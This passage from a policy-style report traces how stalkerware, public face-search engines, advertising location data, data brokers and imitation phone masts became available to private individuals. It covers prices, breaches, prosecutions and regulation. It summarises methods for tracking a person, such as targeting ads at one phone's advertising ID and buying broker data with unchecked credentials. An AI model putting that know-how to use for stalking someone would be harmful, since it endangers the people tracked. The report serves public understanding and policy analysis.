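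Police have apparently used consumer spyware as well. In May 2025, Kenyan police arrested four filmmakers and kept their phones for more than two months. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Spyware installed on Kenyan filmmakers’ phones in police custody* (2025) reports Citizen Lab's finding that someone installed FlexiSPY on two of the phones while the police had them. An officer with a seized phone, like a spouse, has physical access to it and doesn't need a zero-day to install spyware.

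UltraMob, the Italian government spyware that researchers found on Apple's App Store, did not use zero-days either. *Government Malware Was Just Sitting on the Apple App Store for Months* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that it posed as a network diagnostic app, stayed in the store from April to the end of September, and began spying only after the target entered a code. The consumer spyware FlexiSPY had used a similar method 18 years earlier, by 2008. Its maker got it through Symbian's approval process as a fictional backup program called "RBackupPRO", whose spying features stayed off until the buyer typed in a secret code. There is no evidence that UltraMob's developers copied the idea.

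The consumer-first account therefore fits the monitoring of a phone that the buyer can physically access, while trickle-down still fits remote entry, as with Coruna and DarkSword. A single lag for all "phone spyware" would not accurately describe either kind.

### Prices and sellers

In a survey of the market from 2018 or later, Valites and colleagues found 87 vendors, with prices from nothing to $80 a month. A year at the highest price costs $960, which is just within RAND's budget for a lone amateur and less than a hundredth of what NSO charged per phone in 2016. Current prices may differ, but money has not been much of an obstacle since FlexiSPY launched at $50.

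Homeland Security Investigations, a US law enforcement agency, has investigated a similar number of sellers, with more than 100 stalkerware companies examined since June 2021, according to Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. Neither number is a count of separate products, because many sellers put their own brand on someone else's software. FlexiSPY offered resellers an unbranded version, and one of its documents lists more than 40 companies and individuals in 22 countries, though not all of them signed up. By 2008, a kit for generating spy tools under one's own name was on sale for $12,500, and Niemelä suspected that many of the online spy shops were using it.

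### How many people use it

The best figures come from data that stalkerware companies failed to secure. Whittaker counts at least 26 stalkerware operations that have been hacked or have otherwise exposed their data since 2017. Malwarebytes' *Millions of stalkerware users exposed again* (2025) reports the largest customer lists in the table below, from Cocospy and Spyic. SecurityWeek gives the number of Catwatchful accounts, and TechRadar's *Security breach reveals Catwatchful spyware is snooping on thousands of phones* gives the number of victims. TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* covers the most recent leak, from a developer that ran several apps. The oldest entry is a network of near-identical Android apps under different brand names. Whittaker uncovered the network, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group,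 summarised the findings.

| Service | Exposed | Customers | People monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of rebranded Android apps | early 2022 | not given | at least 400,000 |
| Cocospy | February 2025 | 1.81 million email addresses | not given |
| Spyic | February 2025 | 880,167 email addresses | not given |
| Catwatchful | June 2025 | 62,050 accounts | 26,000 |
| uMobix, Geofinder, Peekviewer | February 2026 | 536,000 records | not given |

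Not every customer record corresponds to a victim, because some people open accounts and never install anything, and others are parents watching a young child's phone. Catwatchful, the only service in the table with figures for both customers and victims, had about 0.42 victims per account. At that rate, the Cocospy and Spyic lists would correspond to roughly 1.1 million monitored phones. This is a rough guess, since one small service may not be typical and the same person may be on both lists. The table also leaves out every service that nobody has breached.

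Security companies' detection counts tend to be lower. A company can detect stalkerware only on phones that run its product, and it may miss some even there because, as Niemelä noted, stalkerware vendors try to keep their software away from antivirus researchers. In 2022 EFF wrote that research put the number of victims at tens of thousands a year, and that the true figure was probably much higher. The network that Whittaker had exposed a few months earlier held data on at least 400,000 people, although it had probably collected that data over several years.

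Surveys can instead overstate stalkerware use. Malwarebytes' *TheTruthSpy stalkerware, still insecure, still leaking data* (2024) cites the company's own finding that 62% of people in the United States and Canada admitted to monitoring a partner online. That figure includes looking through a partner's texts or search history, so it is weak evidence of how many had installed an app. The article mainly reports a new leak from TheTruthSpy, a long-running product.

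Stalkerware is also in use across much of the world. Valites and colleagues saw traffic to the vendors' domains from 171 countries in a single day, with Brazil and the United States accounting for nearly half of it. Some of the traffic was from people browsing the vendors' websites, but some went to the servers that collect data from monitored phones. The trade has spread to messaging apps too. ASPI describes a study in which the research group AI Forensics found more than 18,000 references to surveillance tools among 2.8 million messages in 16 Telegram groups, though a reference doesn't necessarily mean a sale.

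Even with these uncertainties, it is clear that lone individuals *commonly use* stalkerware, unlike the phone-hacking kits.

### Prosecutions, bans and app stores

American courts have convicted very few stalkerware sellers. Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in January 2026 to making and selling an illegal interception device. His software recorded the victim's screen, and he advertised it to people who wanted to spy on their spouses. According to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*, an undercover agent posed as a customer and marketing partner to gather evidence. In April a judge fined Fleming $5,000, slightly more than five customers paying $80 a month would bring in over a year, and gave him no prison time beyond the one day he had already served.

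Fleming was the first stalkerware maker convicted in the US since 2014, when the maker of StealthGenie pleaded guilty and was fined $500,000. pcTattletale was one of more than 100 companies that Homeland Security Investigations had looked into. The company had already gone out of business in 2024 after a data breach, so the prosecution did not cause its closure.

The Federal Trade Commission's order of December 2021 banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. SpyFone no longer operates, so the order seems to have worked against that product, but it covers only one company and one man in a market with dozens of sellers. In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the Commission to lift or loosen the order, and most of the 27 public comments opposed him. The commissioners refused in December by two votes to none, noting that he had broken the order's data security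 rules for a time after it took effect.

Australian police also went after the buyers of Imminent Monitor, a $35 program for spying on Windows computers that could be installed remotely by phishing. Police alleged that its author had started writing it at 15 and sold it to more than 14,500 people in 128 countries. The investigation began in 2017 and involved a dozen law enforcement agencies. In late 2019, after seven years of sales, the agencies shut down the website, seized 434 devices and arrested 13 of the heaviest users. Police charged the author in July 2022.

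They also identified 201 Australian buyers, about half of them through PayPal records. ASPI reports that 14 of the 201, or 7%, were named on domestic violence orders, and that 11 of the 14 bought the program while an order was in force or within two years of one. The software ran on computers, so the case gives only indirect evidence about phone apps, but it does show that payment records can lead investigators to customers, though at great expense. Buying spyware is still legal in Australia and only installing it is a crime, so a payment record alone is not enough to convict anyone.

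App stores have done more than the law to exclude stalkerware, but with little effect on supply. Only two of the 87 vendors that Valites and colleagues found were on Google Play. The others sold from their own websites, as Catwatchful did. Apps from outside the store are harder to install, which is one reason the buyer needs time alone with the unlocked phone. Warnings on the phone probably help victims more than exclusion from app stores does. After the Catwatchful breach, Google set Android's built-in scanner to alert people whose phones had the app.

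Nobody seems to have counted how many of the services that close later return under another name. The same software can already be on sale under several names, so returning this way would be easy, and an outsider would find it hard to recognise. Catwatchful kept its name and moved to another provider when its web host suspended its account.

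## Face search: from police databases to public websites

Face search needs only a photograph, so unlike stalkerware, it works on strangers. A *face search engine* takes a picture of a face and returns other pictures of the same person. The pages where those pictures appeared often give a name, an employer or a home town. Police forces had face search first, mostly for searching mugshots. Since 2016, apps and websites have offered it to the public.

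### How a search works

The software first finds the face in the photograph and lines it up in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers called a *template*, which typically has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, according to FacePrivacy AI's *Cost of running a billion face engine*. Developers train the network on many photographs until two pictures of one person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software compares the new template with those already stored for the faces in its collection, scores each pair for similarity and ranks the results. ROC (2025), a US vendor, reports searching 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware.

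A face template contains no name, so in a police database the name comes from the record attached to the stored photograph. A public face-search website usually returns a link to the page where it found the picture, and the user has to work out the name from there.

The operator decides whether the engine returns only faces that score above a *threshold* or a fixed number of best matches, whatever their scores. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out in *Face Recognition* (2026) that with a fixed list, a search for someone who is not in the collection always returns the wrong people.

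### How accurate it has become

Grother illustrates the progress with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to match them, giving them a similarity score that about 1 in 500 pairs of different people would also reach. A 2024 algorithm from the French company Idemia gave them a score that fewer than 1 in 2 million such pairs would reach.

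In 2019, NIST found that the best algorithms, given good portraits, failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. In at least 5% of images, though, the scores were too weak to tell true matches from false ones, and a human had to decide. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold where 1 in 1,000 searches for someone absent from the collection returned a false match. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest search tests, with over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

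Difficult photographs are less of an obstacle than they used to be. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a collection of portraits of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They found him from pictures taken in shadow and in full profile, though a few harder pictures produced weak matches or none. It is still hard to match people who have grown up since their stored picture was taken. An algorithm that the US company Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored picture showed them as young teenagers ten years earlier.

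These tests rely heavily on official photographs, so they only indirectly show how well websites that search photos collected online work. The New York Times tried one such site, PimEyes, on its own reporters. CPO Magazine's *PimEyes Face Search Engine Alarmingly Thorough and Accurate* reports that the site found decades-old pictures, partly hidden faces and faces in blurry crowds. Reporters probably have more pictures online than most people, which makes them easier to find.

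### Why a large collection returns wrong names

A *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts as matches. The expected number of wrong matches in one search is this rate multiplied by the number of photographs searched. Apple puts the rate for unlocking an iPhone with a face at about one in a million. That is low enough for a phone, which compares a stranger's face with one owner's, but a search engine compares a face with millions or billions of photographs.

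The last column of the table is for a much stricter threshold, at which only one in 1,000 searches of a collection of 12 million returns a wrong match. This requires a false match rate of one in 12 billion.

| Photographs in the collection | Expected wrong matches at 1 in a million | Expected wrong matches at 1 in 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million (NIST's large test) | 12 | 0.001 |
| 900 million (PimEyes in its early years) | 900 | 0.075 |
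| 3.5 billion (PimEyes in 2026) | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| 50 billion (rough size of Clearview AI's collection) | 50,000 | 4.2 |

Suppose that ten of the 3.5 billion photographs show the target and that the engine finds them all. *Precision*, the share of returned matches that are right, is then about 0.3% at the looser setting and about 97% at the stricter one. However, a stricter threshold also misses more pictures of the target, which lowers *recall*, the share of the target's pictures that the engine finds. Ranking the matches helps because pictures of the target usually score highest, but it can't help when the target has no pictures in the collection. Even at the stricter setting, about one in four searches for such a person would return somebody else.

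The calculation treats all strangers as equally alike, which they are not. Twins and siblings often match each other, and error rates differ between groups. Grother reports on one algorithm whose threshold was set to give a false positive in 1 of 500 searches. It returned a wrong match in about 1 in 16 searches for women born in East Asia, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe.

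Checking face search results by eye is difficult. In a 2015 experiment that Grother cites, David White and colleagues asked people to pick a target from lists of eight similar faces that an algorithm had selected. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult targets, and trained passport officers did no better than students. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019, and police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in 2020, after face searches led to the wrong man. Both forces had case files that could have exposed the mistake. A private person who subscribes to a face search website has fewer ways to check a match, and a stranger who is wrongly named may never learn why someone is harassing them.

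### From government research to a monthly subscription

Woodrow Bledsoe, an American computer scientist, worked on face recognition for an unnamed intelligence agency in the 1960s. The US Defense Department began a larger programme, FERET, in 1993. According to NIST, it combined sponsored research to develop algorithms with a shared database of faces and regular tests to measure progress.

The FBI began a pilot of its national face search in December 2011 and announced the full system in September 2014. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, reported that the system held about 30 million photographs and gave police 2 to 50 candidates per search. In the FBI's own tests, the right person was among the top 50 in 86% of searches, far below what the best algorithms now achieve.

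Clearview AI, founded in 2017, gave police a much larger collection by copying pictures from social media and other websites. Kashmir Hill revealed the company's work in The New York Times in January 2020, when it had more than 3 billion pictures and offered police annual licences from $2,000. Some private individuals had used the app before most of the police forces that adopted it. Hill later reported that the billionaire John Catsimatidis had used it in 2018 to identify a man having dinner with his daughter. Investors and their friends also had access. The company later said it would sell only to law enforcement.

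PimEyes had no such restriction. Two Polish programmers started it in 2017, and by June 2020 a subscription cost $14.69 a month, or $9.99 for one day, according to Biometric Update's *Another facial recognition firm sees money in biometric mining*. *Face recognition for the masses* reports that anyone could search for free but had to pay to see where the pictures came from.

| Service | Who could use it | Available | Collection | Price |
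|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI national face search | US police | pilot 2011, full system 2014 | about 30 million photographs in 2016 | not sold |
| FindFace | the public | 2016 to 2018 | profiles on one Russian social network | free, with paid options |
| Clearview AI | mainly police | by 2019 | over 3 billion pictures in 2020, roughly 50 billion now | from $2,000 a year in 2020 |
| PimEyes | the public | from 2017 | 900 million faces early on, 3.5 billion pictures in 2026 | $14.69 a month in 2020, $29.99 in 2026 |
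| Eyematch | the public | on sale by May 2026 | unknown | $20.99 a month |

Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* gives the current PimEyes price and collection size, and the price-comparison site xpay gives the price of Eyematch, a rival service. GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet* describes a more expensive PimEyes tier with "deep searches" for $300. The basic PimEyes subscription costs about $360 a year, well within the budget RAND sets for a lone amateur.

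An individual could not afford to build such a service. FacePrivacy AI, an anonymous blog, roughly estimates that storage alone costs $1 million to $6 million a year. About 2,800 PimEyes subscribers would cover the low estimate. Face search is *purchasable* for lone individuals because thousands of customers share the cost of one collection, and it would become harder to buy if the few companies that maintain these collections closed.

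### FindFace: from a public app to Moscow's cameras

In February 2016, the Moscow start-up NtechLab released FindFace, which matched a photograph against profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Profiles usually included a name, so the app often identified strangers. The founders told The Guardian that about 500,000 people had made nearly 3 million searches within a few months, which amounts to *common use*, at least in Russia.

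The photographer Egor Tsvetkov took pictures of strangers on the St Petersburg metro and used FindFace to find many of their profiles. He meant it as a warning. In April 2016, users of a Russian message board used the app to identify women who had appeared in pornography or advertised sex work, and sent the pictures to the women's families and friends.

Moscow's city government announced in 2017 that it was adding NtechLab's technology to its street cameras. The company closed its public app in 2018 to focus on business and government customers, and by early 2020 Moscow was using live face recognition across the city. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester. It found that the police had used face recognition to identify him from pictures posted online and then to locate him in the metro, where they arrested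 him.

The product reached the public before it reached the city's police, which fits the consumer-first account. But because the state controlled the cameras, the police could search the whole city for a named person, while app users could only identify strangers they had photographed.

### What Google and Facebook held back

Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built face search but decided not to release it because people could misuse it. Facebook suggested names for friends in users' photographs but never offered a search for strangers. Hill reported that in early 2017 a Facebook engineer, Tommer Leyvand, showed colleagues a cap-mounted phone that said aloud the names of the people he looked at. Facebook did not release the device.

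Both companies also had much to lose. Facebook already faced a lawsuit over its photo tagging, and a scandal about stalking could have damaged products that billions of people used. A start-up whose only product was face search had little reason to be as cautious.

FindFace appeared less than five years after Schmidt's statement, and PimEyes about six years after it. The restraint caused at most that much delay, since a Google product released in 2011 would have been much less accurate than later ones. Facebook researchers published DeepFace, an early and influential neural network for faces, in 2014, and Google published its own method a year later. In late 2015, NtechLab scored slightly higher than Google in a University of Washington contest to find a face among a million others. FindFace came out about three months later, so the large companies' restraint caused almost no further delay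 once a small firm had matched their methods.

It also did not stop researchers. In 2011, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University photographed student volunteers with a webcam, compared the photos with Facebook pictures using commercially developed software, and identified about a third of the students. By the *demonstrated* standard, a small team could therefore identify strangers from their faces in the same year as Schmidt's statement.

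The restraint still limits what public services can find. Facebook has an enormous collection of pictures linked to names, many visible only to friends, and no public search engine covers it. PimEyes says it doesn't crawl social media, although pictures from Instagram, Twitter and YouTube have appeared in its results.

### I-XRAY and smart glasses

In autumn 2024, the Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that identified strangers through a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The glasses, which cost around $250, supplied the picture, and PimEyes found web pages with matching faces. A language model then picked out the likely name from those pages, and public databases supplied further details. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*, writes that the students retrieved names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, and in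 several cases confirmed them by talking to the person.

The students did not release their code, and their successful encounters are too few to establish an error rate. I-XRAY therefore counts as demonstrated reach. Its main advance was to connect services that people could already buy. The glasses made it easier to take the picture unnoticed, but a phone camera could also have taken it. The language model mattered more, because it automated the reading that a PimEyes user otherwise has to do.

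Meta has since come close to adding face recognition itself. On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the app for Meta's glasses contained code for a feature called NameTag. The feature did not appear to be switched on, but Meta had added core parts as early as January, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. The app was on about 50 million phones. Meta removed the code the day after WIRED's report, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, welcomed the removal as a victory for public pressure.

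Unlike I-XRAY, NameTag compared faces with profiles stored on the wearer's phone, so it could name only people whose profiles were there, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). Meta called the work "purely exploratory". In August, Cox's *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (2026) reported a patent on recognising people to make video highlights of an evening, which shows interest but not a decision to sell the feature. In September, Hawkins's *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (2026) still described face recognition as only a possibility for the next model.

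Meta sold more than 7 million pairs of its smart glasses in 2025, and governments have started to respond. Norway is considering limits on wearable cameras. New York banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts (Constantin, 2026, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*), while Meta made its recording light harder to tamper with. In *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*, Kimery (2026) describes a wider move from warnings to restrictions. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) argues instead for punishing misuse under existing laws and passing a general US privacy law. Rules about glasses would make secret filming harder, but they would not affect someone who uploads an ordinary photograph to PimEyes.

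### The case for public face search

PimEyes presents itself as a way for people to find their own pictures. People whose intimate images were shared without consent can use it to find them online, and people who suspect a romance scam can check whether a profile picture belongs to somebody else. A Tools for Humans review calls it one of the few ways to find out that someone is using your pictures, but notes that nothing stops other people from searching for your face.

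Journalists have also used PimEyes. German police had spent about 30 years looking for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction militant group. In late 2023, the journalist Michael Colborne, working for a German podcast, ran old wanted photographs of her through PimEyes and within about half an hour found recent pictures of a woman in Berlin who resembled her. Police arrested Klette in February 2024, though they credited a separate tip. The law did not clearly allow German police to run such a search themselves, so for a time a journalist with a subscription had a capability that the state lacked.

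If a face search service let people search only for their own faces, victims of image abuse would keep most of the benefit, but journalists and people checking a suspected scammer would not. PimEyes tells users to search only for themselves, and since 2023 it has tried to block searches for children's faces. It does not reliably check that an adult in an uploaded picture is the person searching.

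### What laws, fines and removal requests changed

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 has had the most visible effect. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect a face template, and it lets individuals sue. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over photo tagging, and in November 2021 it said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. In a 2022 settlement under the same law, Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. This closed off one way for lone individuals to get face search, but Clearview could still sell to police in most of the country.

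Fines have had less effect on companies outside a regulator's reach. European authorities have fined Clearview about €100 million in total, including €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024. The Austrian privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that the company had ignored the European rulings. PimEyes moved its registration from Poland to the Seychelles, which made the company harder for European regulators to pursue. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, yet PimEyes was still selling its service in 2026.

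European privacy law also treats the person searching differently from the company. In its October 2026 statement on smart glasses, reproduced by Europrivacy (2026), the European Data Protection Board says the law exempts purely personal activity, such as filming one's family, but covers someone who posts a recording of others on a public social media account. Criminal law, including stalking laws, can apply in either case. But a victim first has to learn of the search, and PimEyes does not notify the people whose faces its customers upload.

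People can ask PimEyes to leave them out of its results, but the pictures stay on the original websites, where other search engines can still find them. The block also depends on face matching, and the company's owner has conceded that it does not always work, because a different picture of the same person may still appear in the results. PimEyes offers help with getting pictures taken down from the websites themselves only from its $79.99 plan upward, which is more than twice the price of the subscription that lets a stranger search.

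## Following a person's movements: advertising data, radio equipment and satellite images

A face search can identify a stranger, but following that person requires other tools. Police have long obtained phone locations from telephone companies or with their own radio equipment, and US intelligence agencies have photographed the ground from orbit since 1960. Private individuals now get some of the same results in the three ways below. The dates given are for the first publicly known use.

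| Route | First state use | First private use | Price to a private user | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising data | 2016 | 2017 | about $1,000 | the target must use apps with ads and stay in one place for some minutes |
| Imitation phone mast | mid-1990s | 2010 | about $1,500 | short range; newer networks resist it |
| Satellite images | 1960 | 2005 to view, 2023 to order by app | free to view, from about $175 to order | too coarse and too infrequent to follow anyone |

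### What an advertisement gives away

Many free apps sell their advertising space in automatic auctions that last less than a second. When someone opens such an app, it sends out a *bid request*, which describes the user to potential advertisers. The request can contain the phone's position and its *advertising ID*, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Losing bidders receive the data too, and some companies take part mainly to collect and resell it. According to Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an average European's data goes out this way a few hundred times a day. Other data brokers get locations from tracking code inside the apps.

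Governments were early buyers of advertising data. Sjouwerman (2024), in *[SCARY] You knew about OSINT, but did you know about ADINT?*, dates Locomotive, a US defence contractor's tool for tracking phones worldwide, to 2016. Pixel Envy's *How the Pentagon Learned to Use Targeted Ads to Find Its Targets* quotes the journalist Byron Tau's account of a supplier offering the contractor a global feed for a few hundred thousand dollars a month. The public had no confirmation that US agencies bought such data until Tau reported it in February 2020.

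### The 2017 experiment

By then, researchers had already shown that a private person could use the advertising system to track someone. In *Surveillance*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Vines (2017) describes how he and his supervisors did this as ordinary advertisers. The service that places the ads reports where each one appeared, so an ad buyer does not need to see the bid requests. The team bought ads aimed at one phone, each tied to a different location. Whichever ad appeared showed where the phone was, and the phone's owner did not have to click on anything.

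The service the team chose required a $1,000 deposit and a website. They used ten volunteers' phones to measure price and reliability, but tracked movements only on ten test phones with invented owners. At the highest of three bids, the team won 90% of the auctions to show ads on these test phones and paid no more than two cents per ad. The deposit would have paid for at least 50,000 ads.

The test phones were carried for seven days on a 2.5-mile commute by foot and bus. The ads revealed the home and the office on the first day of every trial. They revealed a coffee shop and a bus stop only intermittently, though at least once for each phone. They never revealed the bus ride or the walk, because a phone had to stay in a new place for about four minutes before the right ad appeared. In another test, the team watched five campus buildings and detected each visit within ten minutes, with positions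 accurate to about 8 metres. The team could also tell which apps a phone's owner used, including the gay dating app Grindr.

The method worked only when the target opened a suitable app. It also required the phone's advertising ID, which usually means some earlier contact with the phone or its network, so a member of the household has an advantage over a stranger, as with stalkerware. Resetting the ID could take up to five hours to protect the target, because ads aimed at the old ID kept appearing during that time. Opting out of targeted ads in Google's settings had no effect.

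The cost matches the $1,000 that RAND allows a lone amateur. Of the 21 ad-buying services that Vines surveyed, 15 required that much or less to start, although not all of them offered such precise targeting. In a 2017 University of Washington press release, he said that anyone from a foreign agent to "a jealous spouse" could sign up quite easily. The experiment supports *demonstrated* reach, about a year after the first known government tool. It doesn't show that such use is common, because computer security researchers did the work on phones they had prepared. In *ADINT*, the University of Washington's public summary, the team asked advertising networks to vet their customers and refuse ads aimed at very few people.

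### Buying a location from a broker

For some years, private individuals could buy a phone's location, though they could not force a phone company to reveal it. In January 2019, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard that he had paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a phone. The bounty hunter's contact sent a map showing the phone in Queens, New York, accurate to within a few hundred metres.

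The data had passed through several companies. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, alleged that they had sold customers' locations to aggregators, who resold them to other brokers, The Record reported. Each phone company had relied on the buyers to obtain customers' consent. The commission fined the four largest phone companies almost $200 million in 2024. AT&T and Verizon challenged the procedure for imposing the fines and lost 8–1 in the Supreme Court on 4 June 2026, though the justices said the companies need not pay right away, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). Soon after Cox's article, the companies had promised to end the sales. A capability that has become *purchasable* for lone individuals can therefore later stop being so.

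Brokers of advertising data stayed in business. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that a private investigator asked about Locate X, a product of the US company Babel Street that lets customers mark an area on a map, see which phones have been there and follow each one over time. A salesperson told him that only the government and its contractors could buy it. He replied that he was considering some government work, and was told that this was "good enough" and that "they don't actually check".

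During a free two-week trial, the investigator found the homes of several New Jersey police officers and followed a likely juror home from a courthouse car park. Locate X held nearly 100,000 records from several months for one officer, Justyna Maloney. The only app on her iPhone that used its location came from the department store Macy's. The investigator could not conclusively find her husband's iPhone, but because the couple lived together, her records also revealed much about him. Another map showed more than 700 phones at a single abortion clinic, according to 404 Media's *Inside the U.S. Government-Bought Tool That Can Track Phones at Abortion Clinics*.

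The investigator worked for Atlas Data Privacy, which was suing Babel Street, so the company had an interest in alarming results. But journalists from five outlets saw the recordings, and NOTUS saw nearly two hours of them. The main advantage of these records over a tracker is that they show past movements. Webloc, a similar product that Citizen Lab investigated, offers three years of history.

Atlas found that brokers typically charge $10,000 to $50,000 a year for access, 10 to 50 times RAND's budget for a lone amateur. Free samples can avoid this cost. In 2024, German journalists obtained one with 3.6 billion location points and could trace the movements of several million people. The best-documented private misuse was well funded. A Catholic newsletter outed a US priest in 2021 with data from a gay dating app, and The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a Catholic group in Denver had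 spent at least $4 million on app data to identify gay priests. Companies and organised groups can therefore afford broker data, while a lone individual depends on a careless salesperson or a free sample.

Leaks are another possible source of location data. In December 2024, the FTC accused the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel of selling sensitive location data without verifiable consent, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A government document lists Venntel as a supplier to Babel Street. *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker* (Sherman, 2025) reports that hackers posted files from Gravy in early January 2025 and threatened to publish the rest unless it paid by 24 January. Gravy's parent company disclosed that the intruder had entered its cloud storage with a "misappropriated access key", according to MacRumors' *Data Broker Hack Exposes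 Location Info From Millions of iPhone Users* (2025).

The hacked files named thousands of apps, including Tinder and the game Candy Crush. 404 Media's *Candy Crush, Tinder, MyFitnessPal* concluded that much of the data came from ad auctions, probably without the app makers' knowledge. BGR's *Massive Location Data Hack Exposed 30M Records* put the posted sample at more than 30 million location points, less than a hundredth of what the German journalists received in their free trial. Someone searching such a sample for one particular person would be unlikely to find them.

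### Have Apple and Google closed the route?

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. In 2024, using data that included some older records, Atlas estimated that it could find about 80% of Android phones but only 25% of iPhones. Apple's change may not explain the whole gap, because iPhone and Android owners may use different apps. Citizen Lab concluded that Apple had restricted access to location data much more than Google had. Brokers have since concentrated on apps that need the phone's location to work, such as weather, navigation and dating apps.

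Starting in 2022, Google removed precise location sharing from new versions of its advertising software. Old versions were still serving ads in August 2026, according to the advertising analysis firm Pixalate. EFF (2026) found four other companies whose advertising software collects location by default in any Android app that has permission to access location. One of them, BidMachine, received precise coordinates from a QR code scanner with more than 50 million downloads. Another, Verve, rounds the position to an area of about half a square mile, which hides the address but can still reveal a pattern of travel.

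In *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, Cox (2026) published an internal document on the US border agency's use of advertising data. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay up to $2.3 million for a year of Webloc and a companion product, ending in September 2026. Webloc's documents advertise data on up to 500 million devices, and its seller says the people tracked have consented. PhillyVoice's *Your phone knows you're at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) reported that brokers were still tracking visits to health facilities in October 2026, despite the first US penalties. Virginia's ban on selling precise location data, the third by a US state, took effect in July 2026, CybersecAsia reported.

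This method is therefore much more limited on iPhones but still available on Android. Vines ran his tests on Android phones before these changes, so his success rates are a poor guide to what an ad buyer could learn today.

### Imitation phone masts

Phones search for nearby masts and connect to one with a good signal. An *imitation phone mast*, or IMSI catcher, exploits this by posing as part of a real network. Phones in range respond with the permanent number on their SIM cards. Police who know a suspect's number can then home in on the signal, and those who don't can record which phones are present at a meeting or a crime scene. On second-generation (2G) networks, the phone has to prove its identity but the network does not, so an imitation mast can also switch off encryption and listen to calls.

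The FBI has used such equipment since the mid-1990s. Ars Technica reported in 2013 that the StingRay, a model popular with US police, cost about $68,000 and its successor about $135,000. The FBI made local police sign secrecy agreements before they could use the equipment, and some prosecutors dropped charges rather than explain it in court. This secrecy makes it hard to know what others could do at the time.

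In July 2010, the security researcher Kristin Paget showed at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, that one person could build an imitation mast. Hers cost about $1,500, roughly 1/45 of the StingRay's price. About 30 phones in the audience connected to it, and she could record the calls people made. Incoming calls went to voicemail because the real network could not reach the phones. The device worked only on 2G and within a short distance, so following someone across a city would have meant staying close to them. Given these limits and Paget's expertise in radio security, this counts as *demonstrated* reach. It came about 15 years after the FBI's first known use.

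Third- and fourth-generation networks also have to prove their identity to the phone, which makes it much harder to listen in. They do less to hide a phone's location, because the phone can still reveal its permanent number before that check. In 2015, Altaf Shaik and colleagues located phones on 4G networks with equipment that cost around €1,250. The 5G standard allows phones to encrypt the permanent number, but operators have to switch this on, and many 5G networks still rely on 4G equipment for the first connection. Since 2021, Android has offered a setting to turn off 2G, and Apple's Lockdown Mode also turns it off.

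Criminal groups have used imitation phone masts to send scam messages, but not to follow people. Police in France and Britain have arrested drivers who carried the equipment through city streets and sent messages to every phone they passed. There is little sign of lone individuals using it to track anyone, perhaps because they can buy something simpler.

### Bluetooth trackers

A Bluetooth tracker such as Apple's $29 AirTag gives its owner a similar result without any radio equipment. In 2022, Motherboard asked US police departments for their records on AirTags. Eight departments supplied 150 reports covering about eight months. In 50 of these, a woman had called the police because she believed someone was tracking her with a tag. Half of these women could name a man they suspected, usually a former partner.

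Many of the women knew about the tag only because their iPhones had warned them, so the count reflects how well the alerts worked more than how many people were using the tags to stalk. At first, Android users had little protection. The tag itself made a sound, but only after three days away from its owner, a delay Apple shortened in June 2021 to between 8 and 24 hours. Android phones did not automatically warn users about AirTags until Google added the feature in 2023. Even now, a stalker may learn where the target lives before the alert arrives, and the alerts do not cover GPS trackers that report their position through a mobile network.

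### Satellite images

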